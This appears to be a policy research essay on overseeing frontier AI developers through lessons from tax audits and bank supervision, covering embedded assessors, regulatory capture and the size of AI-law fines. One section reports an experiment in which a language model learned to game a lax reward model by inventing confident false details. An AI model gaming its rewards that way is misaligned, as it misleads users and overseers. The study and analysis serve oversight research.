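The IRS audited 93 percent of corporations with at least $20 billion in assets in 2012 but only 38 percent in 2020, according to the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, a research group at Syracuse University. The agency's 2024 plan aimed to raise the audit rate for corporations with more than $250 million in assets to 22.6 percent for the 2026 tax year. The IRS then lost about a quarter of its staff in 2025, so it may well miss that target. Even a policy of auditing all the biggest companies can weaken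 if its funding depends on yearly budgets.

The IRS also supervises a small group of volunteer corporations almost continuously. In its Compliance Assurance Process, which began in 2005, a large corporation tells the agency about major transactions during the year, and the two sides try to agree on the tax before the company files its return. The company gets certainty about its tax sooner, and the IRS sees the transactions while the people who arranged them still remember their reasons. A developer could similarly show supervisors its plans for testing a model before running the tests, which would make it harder to choose a convenient threshold after seeing the results.

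American law requires regulators to examine a bank on site at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is healthy and has less than $3 billion in assets. Most American banks qualify for the longer interval. Regulators supervise the largest banks all year, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps examiners permanently in the offices of the biggest. British regulators also supervise large banks continuously, but they tend not to station examiners there. Most of the work is reading reports and data and asking questions, which supervisors can do from anywhere. AI supervisors might need to be on site mainly when they examine a model's weights, since copying the weights to examine them elsewhere would create another chance for someone to steal them.

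### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

The effect of supervision is hard to measure because regulators watch risky banks more closely. Simply comparing banks under closer and lighter supervision could make supervision look harmful, just as comparing people in hospital with people at home could make hospitals look harmful.

Federal Reserve economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche avoided this problem in a 2021 study. In 1983 the regional supervisor of savings and loan associations, which mostly made home loans, moved its headquarters from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. About three-quarters of its supervisory staff didn't go, and the number of examinations fell by about a third. The move had nothing to do with how risky the region's lenders were, so the researchers could compare those lenders with similar ones elsewhere, before and after 1983.

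With fewer examiners, the lenders grew faster and moved into riskier real estate, and more of them later failed. The failures are weaker evidence than the change in lending, because the 1986 collapse in oil prices hurt Texas and Louisiana, both in the affected region, especially badly.

Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser asked in 2020 whether extra attention also helps banks that already have supervisors. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and supervisors spend more time on the five largest banks in each. A bank in the top five in one district might rank much lower in New York, so the researchers could compare banks of similar size and type that received different amounts of attention. The banks that received more had less risky loans and steadier results, and they grew and earned profits at about the same rate as the others.

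Both studies support the general idea, but bank examiners know what a bad loan looks like and have loan files and repayment histories to check. AI supervisors would have much less to guide them. The results are also averages, and one bad failure can matter more than many small improvements.

Silicon Valley Bank was such a failure. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited their cash. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on the morning of March 10.

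The Federal Reserve's own review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, found that supervisors had noticed many of the problems. The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had criticized how it managed its cash and its risks, and were still preparing an enforcement action over some of these problems. Barr blamed the bank's managers first, but also supervisors who were slow to see how serious the problems were and to act on the ones they found. Weaker rules after 2019 and pressure to gather more evidence before acting had made them more hesitant.

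In 2022 the bank's own tests showed that it was taking too much interest-rate risk, and it responded partly by changing the assumptions in its model so that the risk looked smaller. A developer could do the same with a test for dangerous capabilities. Supervisors who saw the change as it happened would have a good chance of questioning it, but they would also need to be willing to act on the answer.

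The deterrence condition leaves out whether supervisors act on the false statements they find. If they pursue only one in four, the penalty has to be four times as large to deter as much as if they pursued them all. Access can therefore raise *d* a great deal and still deter very little if supervisors don't act.

The bank also grew faster than the system for assigning supervisors. The Federal Reserve moved it to the group that supervises large banks only in 2021, after its average assets over four quarters had passed $100 billion, and the new team needed time to learn about it. AI laws that rely on the previous year's revenue could cause the same delay. A startup with a very capable model and few customers might need close supervision well before its revenue reached $500 million.

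### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

No American law yet puts supervisors inside AI companies, but two developers have let in outside assessors voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outsiders and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same month.

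Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and office space. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, although it can require them to remove some sensitive details.

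OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes separate tasks for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks more like contract work than assessment.

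The terms for three of the teams differ considerably:

| Assessor | Team or length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Employee-like, including internal tools | No veto by Anthropic, which can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and pre-approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
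| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts | Results on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the pilot does not give Transluce employee-level access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give the full findings, including those about unreleased models, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public therefore won't see the results for unreleased models, which outsiders can't test themselves.

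Critics also object to the limits on talking to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four teams seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

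These limits matter a lot for *d*. In the log-file example, the best evidence would be the engineer's worried message, which an assessor without Slack access can't find. The engineer could come forward, but might hesitate if the company would hear about it first. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. It can, however, say when OpenAI has declined to confirm a claim.

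Some supporters of continuous supervision would keep private assessors even if a government required the access. They point out that government is short of expertise and that groups like METR already know how the companies work. They also think it would be too intrusive for officials to sit in on a private company's daily business. The government would ask the assessors to investigate an incident or check a safeguard, then decide for itself what to do about the results.

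California may try something similar. On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would require "state-assigned embedded evaluators" at every developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, met the threshold for a mandatory report under SB 53. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from what companies chose to disclose.

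The bill would widen the definition of a reportable incident and cut the deadline to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. It would also let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, for example to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about one. Basing the threshold on spending instead of revenue would help cover startups with powerful models but few customers.

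### When supervisors become too close to a company

The main objection to continuous supervision is that it encourages **regulatory capture**, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. Supervisors may go easy on a company that could later hire them at several times their salary. They may also come to share the views of the company's staff after spending two years among them. Because supervisors have so much discretion, either kind of capture can affect what they investigate and what they let pass.

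The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found signs of regulatory capture in its own staff. After the 2008 financial crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. People he interviewed described colleagues who deferred to the banks and avoided confrontation, and one said that capture was visible within three weeks of a supervisor starting the job.

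Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a harsher version of the argument about AI. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks many METR staff would fail the independence rules for financial auditors. The essay also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has.

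METR relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, which addresses some of the financial worry but less of the social one. AI companies also give it free use of their models. The complaint about authority seems the strongest. A bank can't ask its examiners to leave, but a developer can end a voluntary arrangement, and an assessor who knows this may hesitate to publish damaging findings. A law like AB 1 could remove that pressure by having the state assign the evaluators.

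Bank regulators limit capture in several ways. They move examiners to a different bank every few years, and American law bars some senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the government. OpenAI's program also includes rules on conflicts and cooling-off periods. But rotation loses some of the knowledge that makes continuous supervision attractive, and there are few large AI developers to rotate between. A long cooling-off period might also deter the people a regulator needs, because a year is a long time to be away from the leading companies in this field.

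The prospect of a job in industry may do less harm than people assume. In a 2014 study of American bank regulators' careers, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more regulators left for banks during periods of strict enforcement. This suggests that banks wanted people who understood the rules, since a bank seeking leniency would have less reason to hire from a strict regulator. The finding doesn't rule out individual cases of leniency, or the slower effect on supervisors of spending every day with the same people.

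Using more than one supervisor helps to reveal leniency because their decisions can be compared. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues studied state and federal supervisors who took turns examining the same American banks on a fixed schedule. The federal supervisors lowered the banks' ratings about twice as often as the state supervisors. Because the schedule set the order of examinations, the difference probably came from the supervisors and not from changes at the banks.

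AI assessors could compare findings in a similar way if two teams examined the same thing. OpenAI has mostly given its four teams different tasks, so a lenient team won't stand out. A single team can also ask several companies the same question, which makes an unusual company easier to notice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally.

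Bank supervision mostly lacks the safeguard of publication. Bank examiners' findings are confidential, so the public learned about the 31 findings at Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank had failed. When an assessor publishes its findings, outsiders have a chance to notice conclusions that are too lenient.

That only works if the evidence is published too. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the details could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence that were missing, so readers know roughly what they can't check, but they still have to take METR's word for what the evidence showed.

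Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that letting assessors publish only their verdicts is especially harmful in AI, where there is no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. Bank examiners also form private opinions, but they can draw on decades of bank failures. If AI assessors can't publish their reasoning, other researchers can't challenge it or turn it into a standard.

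## Do audits and penalties make reports more truthful?

Tax agencies can test whether audits and penalties make reports more truthful by choosing at random whom to audit or warn, then looking at what those people report next. Much as theory predicts, ordinary taxpayers report more income when they expect an audit or have just had one. Most of the increase is in income that nobody else reports to the agency. The evidence on rich people and companies is thinner and less encouraging, and a frontier AI developer has more in common with them than with ordinary taxpayers.

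### Warning people that an audit is coming

In January 1995 the Minnesota Department of Revenue wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers to say that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. It compared them with 3,449 similar taxpayers who got no letter. Coleman (1996), in *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*, the department's official report, found that recipients with incomes of up to $100,000 paid about 6 percent more state tax than the control group, after allowing for tax paid the year before.

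Most of the effect came from people who could easily hide income. These people had business or farm income and paid tax in instalments because nobody withheld it for them. They paid almost 10 percent more, or $186 on average, while everyone else in this income range paid only $36 more. In *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod interpret the extra payments as a sign that people had been underreporting.

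The 6 percent figure overstates the letter's effect on the whole population, because the department deliberately included a large share of likely evaders. Adjusting for this cuts the average gain from $87 to $41, which is small enough that chance could explain it. A more precise measure, the balance people still owed when they filed, showed a clear rise of $51.

Some of the people who responded most to the letter seem to have corrected themselves quietly. They sent the state extra instalments after it arrived but before they filed, which could spare them a late-payment penalty. A developer that learns an audit is coming might likewise file an overdue incident report the week before. The regulator would want that report, but it shouldn't treat a clean audit as proof that the company had been reporting properly all along.

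In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) report a larger experiment that varied the chance of an audit. They worked with the Danish tax agency on a sample of about 42,800 people. The agency audited a randomly chosen half without warning and did not audit the other half, whatever their returns looked like. The next year it sent letters to some employees in both halves. One version said the agency would certainly audit the recipient, and another said it would audit half of the people who got the letter.

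The Danish tax agency fills in returns before sending them to taxpayers, so the researchers could see who changed the figures after getting a letter. Both letters made people more likely to raise their reported income, and the letter saying that an audit was certain had the larger effect. People therefore respond to the audit probability, *p*, at least when they learn it from an official letter.

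Minnesota also tested moral appeals. It sent about 20,000 people a letter explaining what their taxes paid for, and another 20,000 a letter saying that most people pay honestly. Coleman found a modest gain from the second letter and none from the first. Kleven and colleagues report that a later analysis by the three economists found that neither letter worked. Either way, the prospect of an audit did more than the moral appeals.

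### The high earners who reported less

*The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998) found that people with incomes over $100,000 reacted differently to the Minnesota letter. Their reported income fell sharply compared with the control group's.

The official report is more cautious. It found no clear change in the high earners' average tax, because some of their incomes varied greatly from year to year, but a statistical test that gives little weight to extreme values did show a modest fall. The analysis included only 582 high earners, counting the control group, and Kleven and colleagues describe the fall as not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Still, the high earners who received the letter showed no sign of the improvement seen among everyone else.

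Blumenthal and colleagues suggest that these taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation. Someone who expects an examiner to dispute some deductions may claim more at the start, to have something to give up. Slemrod thought that the letter might have changed what the taxpayers and their advisers discussed. He ruled out the simpler explanation that it sent people to a tax adviser, because most of them already had one, according to the University of Michigan's *Tax time brings out procrastinators and evaders*.

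A developer's lawyers could treat a safety report in the same way. Suppose the safety team writes that a model "gave substantial help with two steps of making a nerve agent". If the company expects an auditor to read the underlying test results, the lawyers might change this to "showed some uplift on certain tasks, within the range we consider acceptable". The prospect of an audit would then have made the report easier to defend but less informative to the regulator.

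Auditing rich people can be worthwhile even if warning them isn't. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) estimated that an extra $1 spent on auditing Americans in the top tenth by income brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for those in the bottom half. This is a reason for AI regulators to carry out the audits they announce, since a threat alone may have little effect on a company with good advisers.

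### Income that someone else also reports

Kleven and colleagues studied the results of unannounced tax audits in Denmark. In the 2010 version of their paper, they found that people failed to report about 37 percent of the income that no one else reported to the tax authority. For income that an employer, bank or pension fund reported, the figure was 0.3 percent. These third parties reported about 95 percent of all income, so evasion came to 1.8 percent of reported income overall.

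These figures suggest that most taxpayers are unable to cheat, rather than unwilling, because their employers and banks report the same income. Having income that nobody else reported predicted evasion much better than age, sex, marital status or church membership did.

People aren't randomly assigned a type of income, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the people who earn each type. A plumber, for example, may have chosen the trade partly because he could work for cash. But the gap is so large that these differences are unlikely to explain most of it.

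British results are less dramatic. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) studied people in the UK who file their own tax returns, about a third of taxpayers there. They failed to report 26.1 percent of self-employment income and 3.5 percent of employment income. A second source of information, such as an employer's report, limited how much people misreported but was a poor guide to whether they misreported at all, since over a quarter of those with employment income got something wrong.

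For AI, this suggests that a legislature should look for second sources of information before it decides how many audits to fund. Cloud providers and outside evaluators could report directly to the regulator, but statements about what happens only on a company's own servers would still lack a second source, as in the case of the 37 percent figure.

### How long an audit's effect lasts

The British study also followed people for years after their audits. HM Revenue and Customs, the UK tax authority, selects some returns at random and doesn't tell people that their selection was random. Between the 1998–99 and 2008–09 tax years it selected over 53,000 returns, but its staff had time to audit only about two-thirds of them. Advani and colleagues compared each selected person with six others who could have been selected but weren't.

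About 36 percent of the audited people had underpaid. The average audit, including those that found nothing, brought in £826 of unpaid tax. Over the next five years, the audited people also reported an extra £1,230 of tax each, about 1.5 times what the audit had found. The effect was largest two years after the audited return and nearly vanished by the eighth year. In the published version of the paper, Advani and colleagues attribute 60 to 65 percent of the revenue from an audit to these changes in later reporting.

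Only people whose audits had uncovered errors changed what they reported, and they did so whether or not they had to pay a penalty. The effect on reported pension income was still about 80 percent of its peak six years later, while the effects on self-employment income and dividends were close to zero after three years.

Advani and colleagues think that audits work mainly by giving the tax authority information. If an examiner has found that someone receives a pension of £9,000, a return showing £4,000 the next year will look wrong. But a builder who earned £40,000 last year might really have earned £25,000 this year, so last year's audit soon stops being useful. If audits had mainly made people more afraid of being caught, the effect should have faded at the same speed for every type of income.

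Some facts about an AI developer, like a pensioner's income, change little from year to year. An auditor who learns how a company logs its safety tests, who approves a release and which monitoring systems it runs can more easily spot a false statement about them a year later. Test results vary more, as a builder's income does, because a new model can score very differently from the last one. Auditing one model therefore probably does little to keep the company honest about the next. This favours checking new models often and slow-moving procedures less often.

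American results for individuals are similar. Jason DeBacker and colleagues found that the extra income people reported in the years after a random audit was also worth about 1.5 times what the audit recovered. But according to *Academic Research on Tax Compliance*, a summary on the economist Larry Summers's website, the same researchers found that sophisticated individuals and corporations misreported more aggressively after an audit.

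DeBacker's 2015 study of corporations found that they took more aggressive tax positions for a few years after an audit and then pulled back. Companies may think another audit is unlikely for a while, or may have learned from the last one what examiners miss. Laboratory experiments with students have found a similar drop in honesty straight after an audit, though Advani and colleagues did not find this among British taxpayers. An AI regulator that audits each company at fixed, long intervals would encourage companies to report less truthfully after each audit.

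### The effect on people who are never audited

An audit can also influence people who only hear about it. A tax preparer may warn other clients after one gets into trouble, and someone who is audited may tell a neighbour. These indirect effects could easily be larger than the direct ones, since an agency audits so few people, but they are hard to measure because nobody knows who has heard about which audits.

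Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, an IRS research paper, used the agency's random audits to estimate the combined effect. They took these steps:

1. They collected the results of the random audits for the 2006 to 2014 tax years, which show how much each person in the sample had misreported.
2. They divided taxpayers into 12 groups by income and type of return, and worked out what share of each group the IRS had audited two years earlier. They used the earlier rate because people find out about audits only after a delay.
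3. They tested whether misreporting rose as audit rates fell, after allowing for differences in people's true income and other characteristics.
4. They converted the change in misreporting into tax and compared it with what the audits had cost.

When the audit rate fell by one percentage point, misreporting rose by about $806 per return for income with little or no third-party reporting, and by $139 for pensions, interest and similar income. There was no clear effect for wages. A one-point fall is very large, because the overall audit rate was only about 1 percent.

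The table shows their estimates of how much revenue the IRS got for each dollar it spent on audits:

| Taxpayer's income | From the audits themselves | From better reporting by others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | $2.00 | $5.70–6.20 | $7.70–8.20 |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | $2.80 | $9.40–14.10 | $12.20–16.90 |
| $200,000 to $400,000 | $3.10 | $15.00–22.30 | $18.10–25.40 |
| $400,000 and over | $8.90 | $7.80–12.40 | $16.70–21.30 |
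| Everyone | $3.30 | $9.60–13.10 | $12.90–16.40 |

The total return is therefore between 13:1 and 16:1, and most of it comes from people the IRS didn't audit. The lower end of each range leaves out the effects that could be due to chance.

These estimates are weaker evidence than the experimental ones because nobody assigned audit rates at random. The rates fell mostly because the IRS had less money, and the researchers had to compare earlier years with later ones. A recession began and ended during this period, and its effect on honesty, or that of anything else that changed, could be mixed up with the effect of fewer audits. The estimate for income with little third-party reporting is also statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds.

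Earlier studies put the indirect effect at 2 to 11 times the direct one, though some found mixed results. The estimate of 3 to 4 times is towards the low end of that range, which is mildly reassuring. The indirect effect is probably real and fairly large, but the exact ratio is too uncertain to rely on.

### The IRS staff cuts of 2025 and 2026

The IRS shrank from about 102,000 employees at the start of 2025 to about 75,000 by the middle of the year, and lost roughly a quarter of the revenue agents who carry out its more complicated audits. The cuts might serve as a natural test of whether people cheat more when a tax agency shrinks, but there are no results yet.

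The direct loss from cutting IRS audits is the tax those audits would have collected, and it is the easier part to estimate. At the average return in the table, each $100 million cut from individual audits would lose about $330 million in tax. The actual loss depends on which audits the IRS drops, because audits of the richest taxpayers bring in over four times as much per dollar spent as audits of people earning under $100,000.

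Any change in honesty would come on top of that. In March 2025 the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, estimated that halving the IRS's staff would reduce revenue by roughly $400 billion over ten years. If people also became much more willing to cheat, the loss could reach $2.4 trillion. The difference depends on an assumption about how taxpayers would behave, and the IRS has so far lost about a quarter of its staff rather than half.

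An earlier decline in audit rates gives some idea of what to expect. Plumley and colleagues note that rates had generally fallen for over a decade as the agency's resources shrank. They estimate that the fall between 2009 and 2012 saved $211 million in enforcement costs but lost almost $2.2 billion in voluntary payments from 2011 to 2014. This estimate comes from the same model as the ratios above, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

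The recent cuts probably haven't had their full effect on taxpayers' honesty. If taxpayers take about two years to notice a change in audit rates, the 2025 returns, filed in 2026, are the first that could show a reaction. Random audits of those returns probably won't produce results before 2028, and the IRS's smaller samples will make them less precise. A fall in tax receipts in the meantime could have many other causes, such as a weaker economy or lower tax rates.

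A government that cut its AI auditors would face the same delay, and without those auditors it could not tell whether reports had become less truthful.

### Whether certainty or severity deters more

None of the experiments so far can settle the argument over rare audits with large penalties. The Minnesota and Danish letters raised the chance of an audit but did not change the penalty, so the expected penalty rose too. To compare the effects of certainty and severity, a researcher has to make audits more likely and penalties smaller, so that the expected penalty stays the same. Tax agencies have had little reason to run such an experiment, and it would be unfair to the people who were assigned the heavier penalty.

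In a 2013 review of studies of crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that there is much stronger evidence that the chance of being caught deters people than that the length of a prison sentence does. One reason is that many offenders don't know what the sentence is or don't think that far ahead. Like the felony estimates that Becker cited, this finding may not apply to a company facing a fine.

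In laboratory tax games, players earn money, report their earnings and face a chance of an audit. According to a summary of these experiments by Kleven and colleagues, higher penalties and more frequent audits both increase honesty, but neither has much effect at realistic levels. However, the players are mostly students and the amounts at stake are small.

The most relevant field experiment may be one that Marcelo Bergolo and colleagues ran with Uruguay's tax authority. They sent letters to about 20,000 small and medium-sized firms, and some of the letters stated the firm's chance of being audited and the size of the penalty. Firms that received information about audits paid more tax. But firms told of a high audit probability or a heavy penalty didn't pay noticeably more than firms told of a low probability or a light penalty. The researchers compared audits to scarecrows, suggesting that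 audits deter evasion by frightening firms rather than by changing their calculations.

This result counts against fine-tuning either *p* or *F* for small firms, since mentioning an audit produced most of the effect. A developer with a compliance department is harder to frighten and better able to compare gains with expected losses. If it does so, a larger fine should deter it about as well as more frequent audits with the same expected penalty. Most of the evidence that certainty of punishment deters better than severity comes from people who don't make this comparison.

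### Audits in the training of a language model

Computer scientists can vary how often they audit while keeping the expected fine constant, which tax agencies can't do. Wang, Du and colleagues did this with audits of a language model during training (*Rent-Seeking Language Models*, October 2026).

Developers often train a model by having a second model, called a reward model, score its answers. The first model learns to give answers that score well, which aren't always good answers. In this experiment, the reward model gave higher scores for confident detail without checking whether it was true. By the end of training, the first model invented details in 97 percent of its answers about studies, towns and companies that didn't exist. A company could similarly learn to write what its regulator likes to read, even if it isn't true.

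An audit replaced the usual score with one from two larger and more reliable reward models. If the usual score had been much too generous, the model also lost points in proportion to the excess. The researchers set the fine so that the audit probability multiplied by the fine always came to 1. After training, other models compared its answers with those it gave before this stage of training:

| Chance of an audit | Size of fine | Share of comparisons won |
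|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | about 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Judged quality rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold rise in the audit probability, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 6.5 points, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear. Rare audits with severe fines were barely better than no audits. Most of the improvement came as the audit probability rose from 2 to 5 percent, which suggests that audits needn't be very common to help, although Wang and colleagues trained only three models at each setting.

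The rare, severe audits made the model exploit its regulator less, but other models hardly preferred its answers. Without audits, 41 percent of the model's apparent progress on the usual score didn't correspond to better answers, compared with 20 percent when there was a 2 percent chance of an audit.

Part of the explanation is specific to how such models learn. Training adjusts a model slightly after each batch of answers, so when fines are rare and huge, the few answers that happen to be fined dominate the adjustment and the model learns erratically. More frequent audits also give the model more accurate scores, which could improve its answers even without deterrence. To check this, the researchers audited 5 percent of answers without imposing fines. The model won 68.0 percent of comparisons, so the fines seem to account for most of the gain at that audit rate.

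These models were tiny by current standards, with between 1 and 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). More importantly, a model in training changes only in response to the scores it receives, without reading the rule or working out its odds, whereas a company can read about a $1 billion fine and change its behaviour before anyone pays it. The experiment is an analogy to companies but provides no evidence about them, and Wang and colleagues make no claim about real regulators.

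The analogy might fit some managers better than the company as a whole. If a regulator audits 2 percent of reports, a manager who signs four a year has about a 15 percent chance of facing an audit in two years. A manager who expects to change jobs by then may learn from experience that nothing happens. At a 20 percent audit rate, the chance is about 83 percent.

### What carries over to a large AI developer

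Large companies respond to audit rates. Plumley and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Jeffrey Hoopes, Devan Mescall and Jeffrey Pittman, who found that doubling the audit rate for American corporations raised the share of profits they paid in tax by 7 percent, for example from 25 percent to about 26.75 percent. Many of the tax executives they surveyed also said they took note of past audit rates.

That is a modest response to a doubling, and it concerns how aggressively companies interpret tax law more than whether they lie. This may be the better comparison for safety reports, since many of their important statements are judgements. It suggests that more audits would lead a developer to interpret its own test results somewhat more cautiously.

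Ordinary taxpayers may be honest largely because they overestimate how common audits are and because a letter from the tax office alarms them. With ten developers and a published audit plan, companies would know their exact odds of being audited, so neither would have much effect. If a regulator announced audits but didn't carry them out, the companies' lawyers would notice, and the announcement would probably lose its effect within a year or two.

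The indirect return of 10 to 13 dollars for each dollar spent doesn't apply to AI developers either. It comes from millions of people who hear about audits but are never audited themselves. If a regulator audits every large developer, there is no one left to deter this way, except perhaps a few smaller companies. Other developers would certainly hear about a severe penalty, but the news would matter mainly because it showed that the regulator was willing to impose one.

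Repeated audits could help the regulator, because an auditor who returns every year can compare a company's new report with what the last audit established. This seems to be how audits constrain British taxpayers. But the company may also learn which records the auditor never asks for. Changing some of the questions each year and choosing some records at random would make that knowledge less useful.

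The tax experiments also had a simple measure of success, because people who stop hiding income pay more tax. An AI regulator has no measure that simple. If developers report twice as many incidents after audits begin, they may have become more honest or may be having more incidents. To tell the difference, the regulator could sample alerts from each company's monitoring software from before and after audits begin, and compare the share of serious alerts that led to a report.

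## Are the penalties in AI law large enough?

The fines in the three state laws are far too small to deter the largest developers from telling a profitable lie. The EU's AI Act allows fines that could be large enough if audits are fairly common and usually find the lie. In America, most of the deterrence has to come from other losses, such as delayed releases, lost customers or lawsuits by investors.

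### The maximum fines

The table shows the most a developer could pay for one false statement or missing report. The state figures come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute; the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026); and the act passed by the Illinois General Assembly. The others come from the European Commission's *Article 101* and the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. The last column assumes annual turnover of $50 billion.

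| Law | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 0.002% to 0.006% |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 0.002% to 0.006% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of the preceding year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% |
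| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately | 0.002% a day, or 0.7% for a full year |

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, the company took in $1 million roughly every eight minutes. Alphabet, which owns Google, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024 and took in that much about every 90 seconds. Anthropic also made an operating loss in the third quarter, so a fine set as a share of that quarter's profit would have been zero, a problem the EU avoids by basing fines on revenue.

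New York originally allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million. It cut both by 90 percent in 2026, bringing them closer to California's (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Even the original $30 million fine would have been less than four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls California's $1 million maximum fine "a high ceiling" that is likely to encourage compliance. That may be true when a company has little to gain from lying. A state can also pursue several violations at once, but to reach a total of $300 million, California would have to prove 300 violations and New York 101.

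The state penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, so the penalty sections set no fine for a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident or lies about catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act's daily counting would matter most for missing reports. A company that hid an incident for 300 days could owe $300 million. The fine for a false statement might not keep growing, because a court could decide that the violation ended on the day the company published the statement. The bill's main ban on false statements also covers only the report that accompanies a new model, and only statements that the company knew to be false or misleading. The bill would restrict state laws on the same subjects, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), so its fines would probably replace state fines rather than add to them.

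### A $300 million lie

Suppose that a false safety statement lets a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion release a model early, and that the early release is worth $300 million to the company. Both figures are assumptions, but they are plausible. The gain is less than two days of Anthropic's recent revenue. Anthropic's turnover for 2026 would be close to $50 billion if its fourth quarter matched its third. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports $16.3 billion for the first half.

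Lying stops being profitable when the expected fine (*p* × *d* × *F*) is at least as large as the gain (*G*). If an early release were worth $300 million, a company that lied to get it would still come out $299 million ahead under California's law, even if the state audited every report and every audit found the lie. The company would pay a $1 million fine, and the law's penalty section doesn't take back the gain. Lying would still be profitable if the early release were worth only a tenth as much.

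Under the EU's law, the maximum fine is 3 percent of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion. The gain is a fifth of that, so *p* × *d* has to be at least 20 percent. The regulator has to audit 20 percent of reports if audits always find the lie, and 40 percent if they find it half the time. If audits find fewer than one lie in five, even auditing every report isn't enough.

The same calculation can be turned around to show how large a penalty each audit policy would need:

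| Chance of an audit | Share of lies that audits find | Penalty needed | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | $333 million | 0.7% |
| 100% | 50% | $600 million | 1.2% |
| 20% | 50% | $3 billion | 6% |
| 5% | 50% | $12 billion | 24% |
| 1% | 50% | $60 billion | 120% |

The EU's maximum fine would be large enough only in the first two rows. Rare audits would require fines far above any in these laws. At a 1 percent audit rate, the fine would exceed the company's annual revenue.

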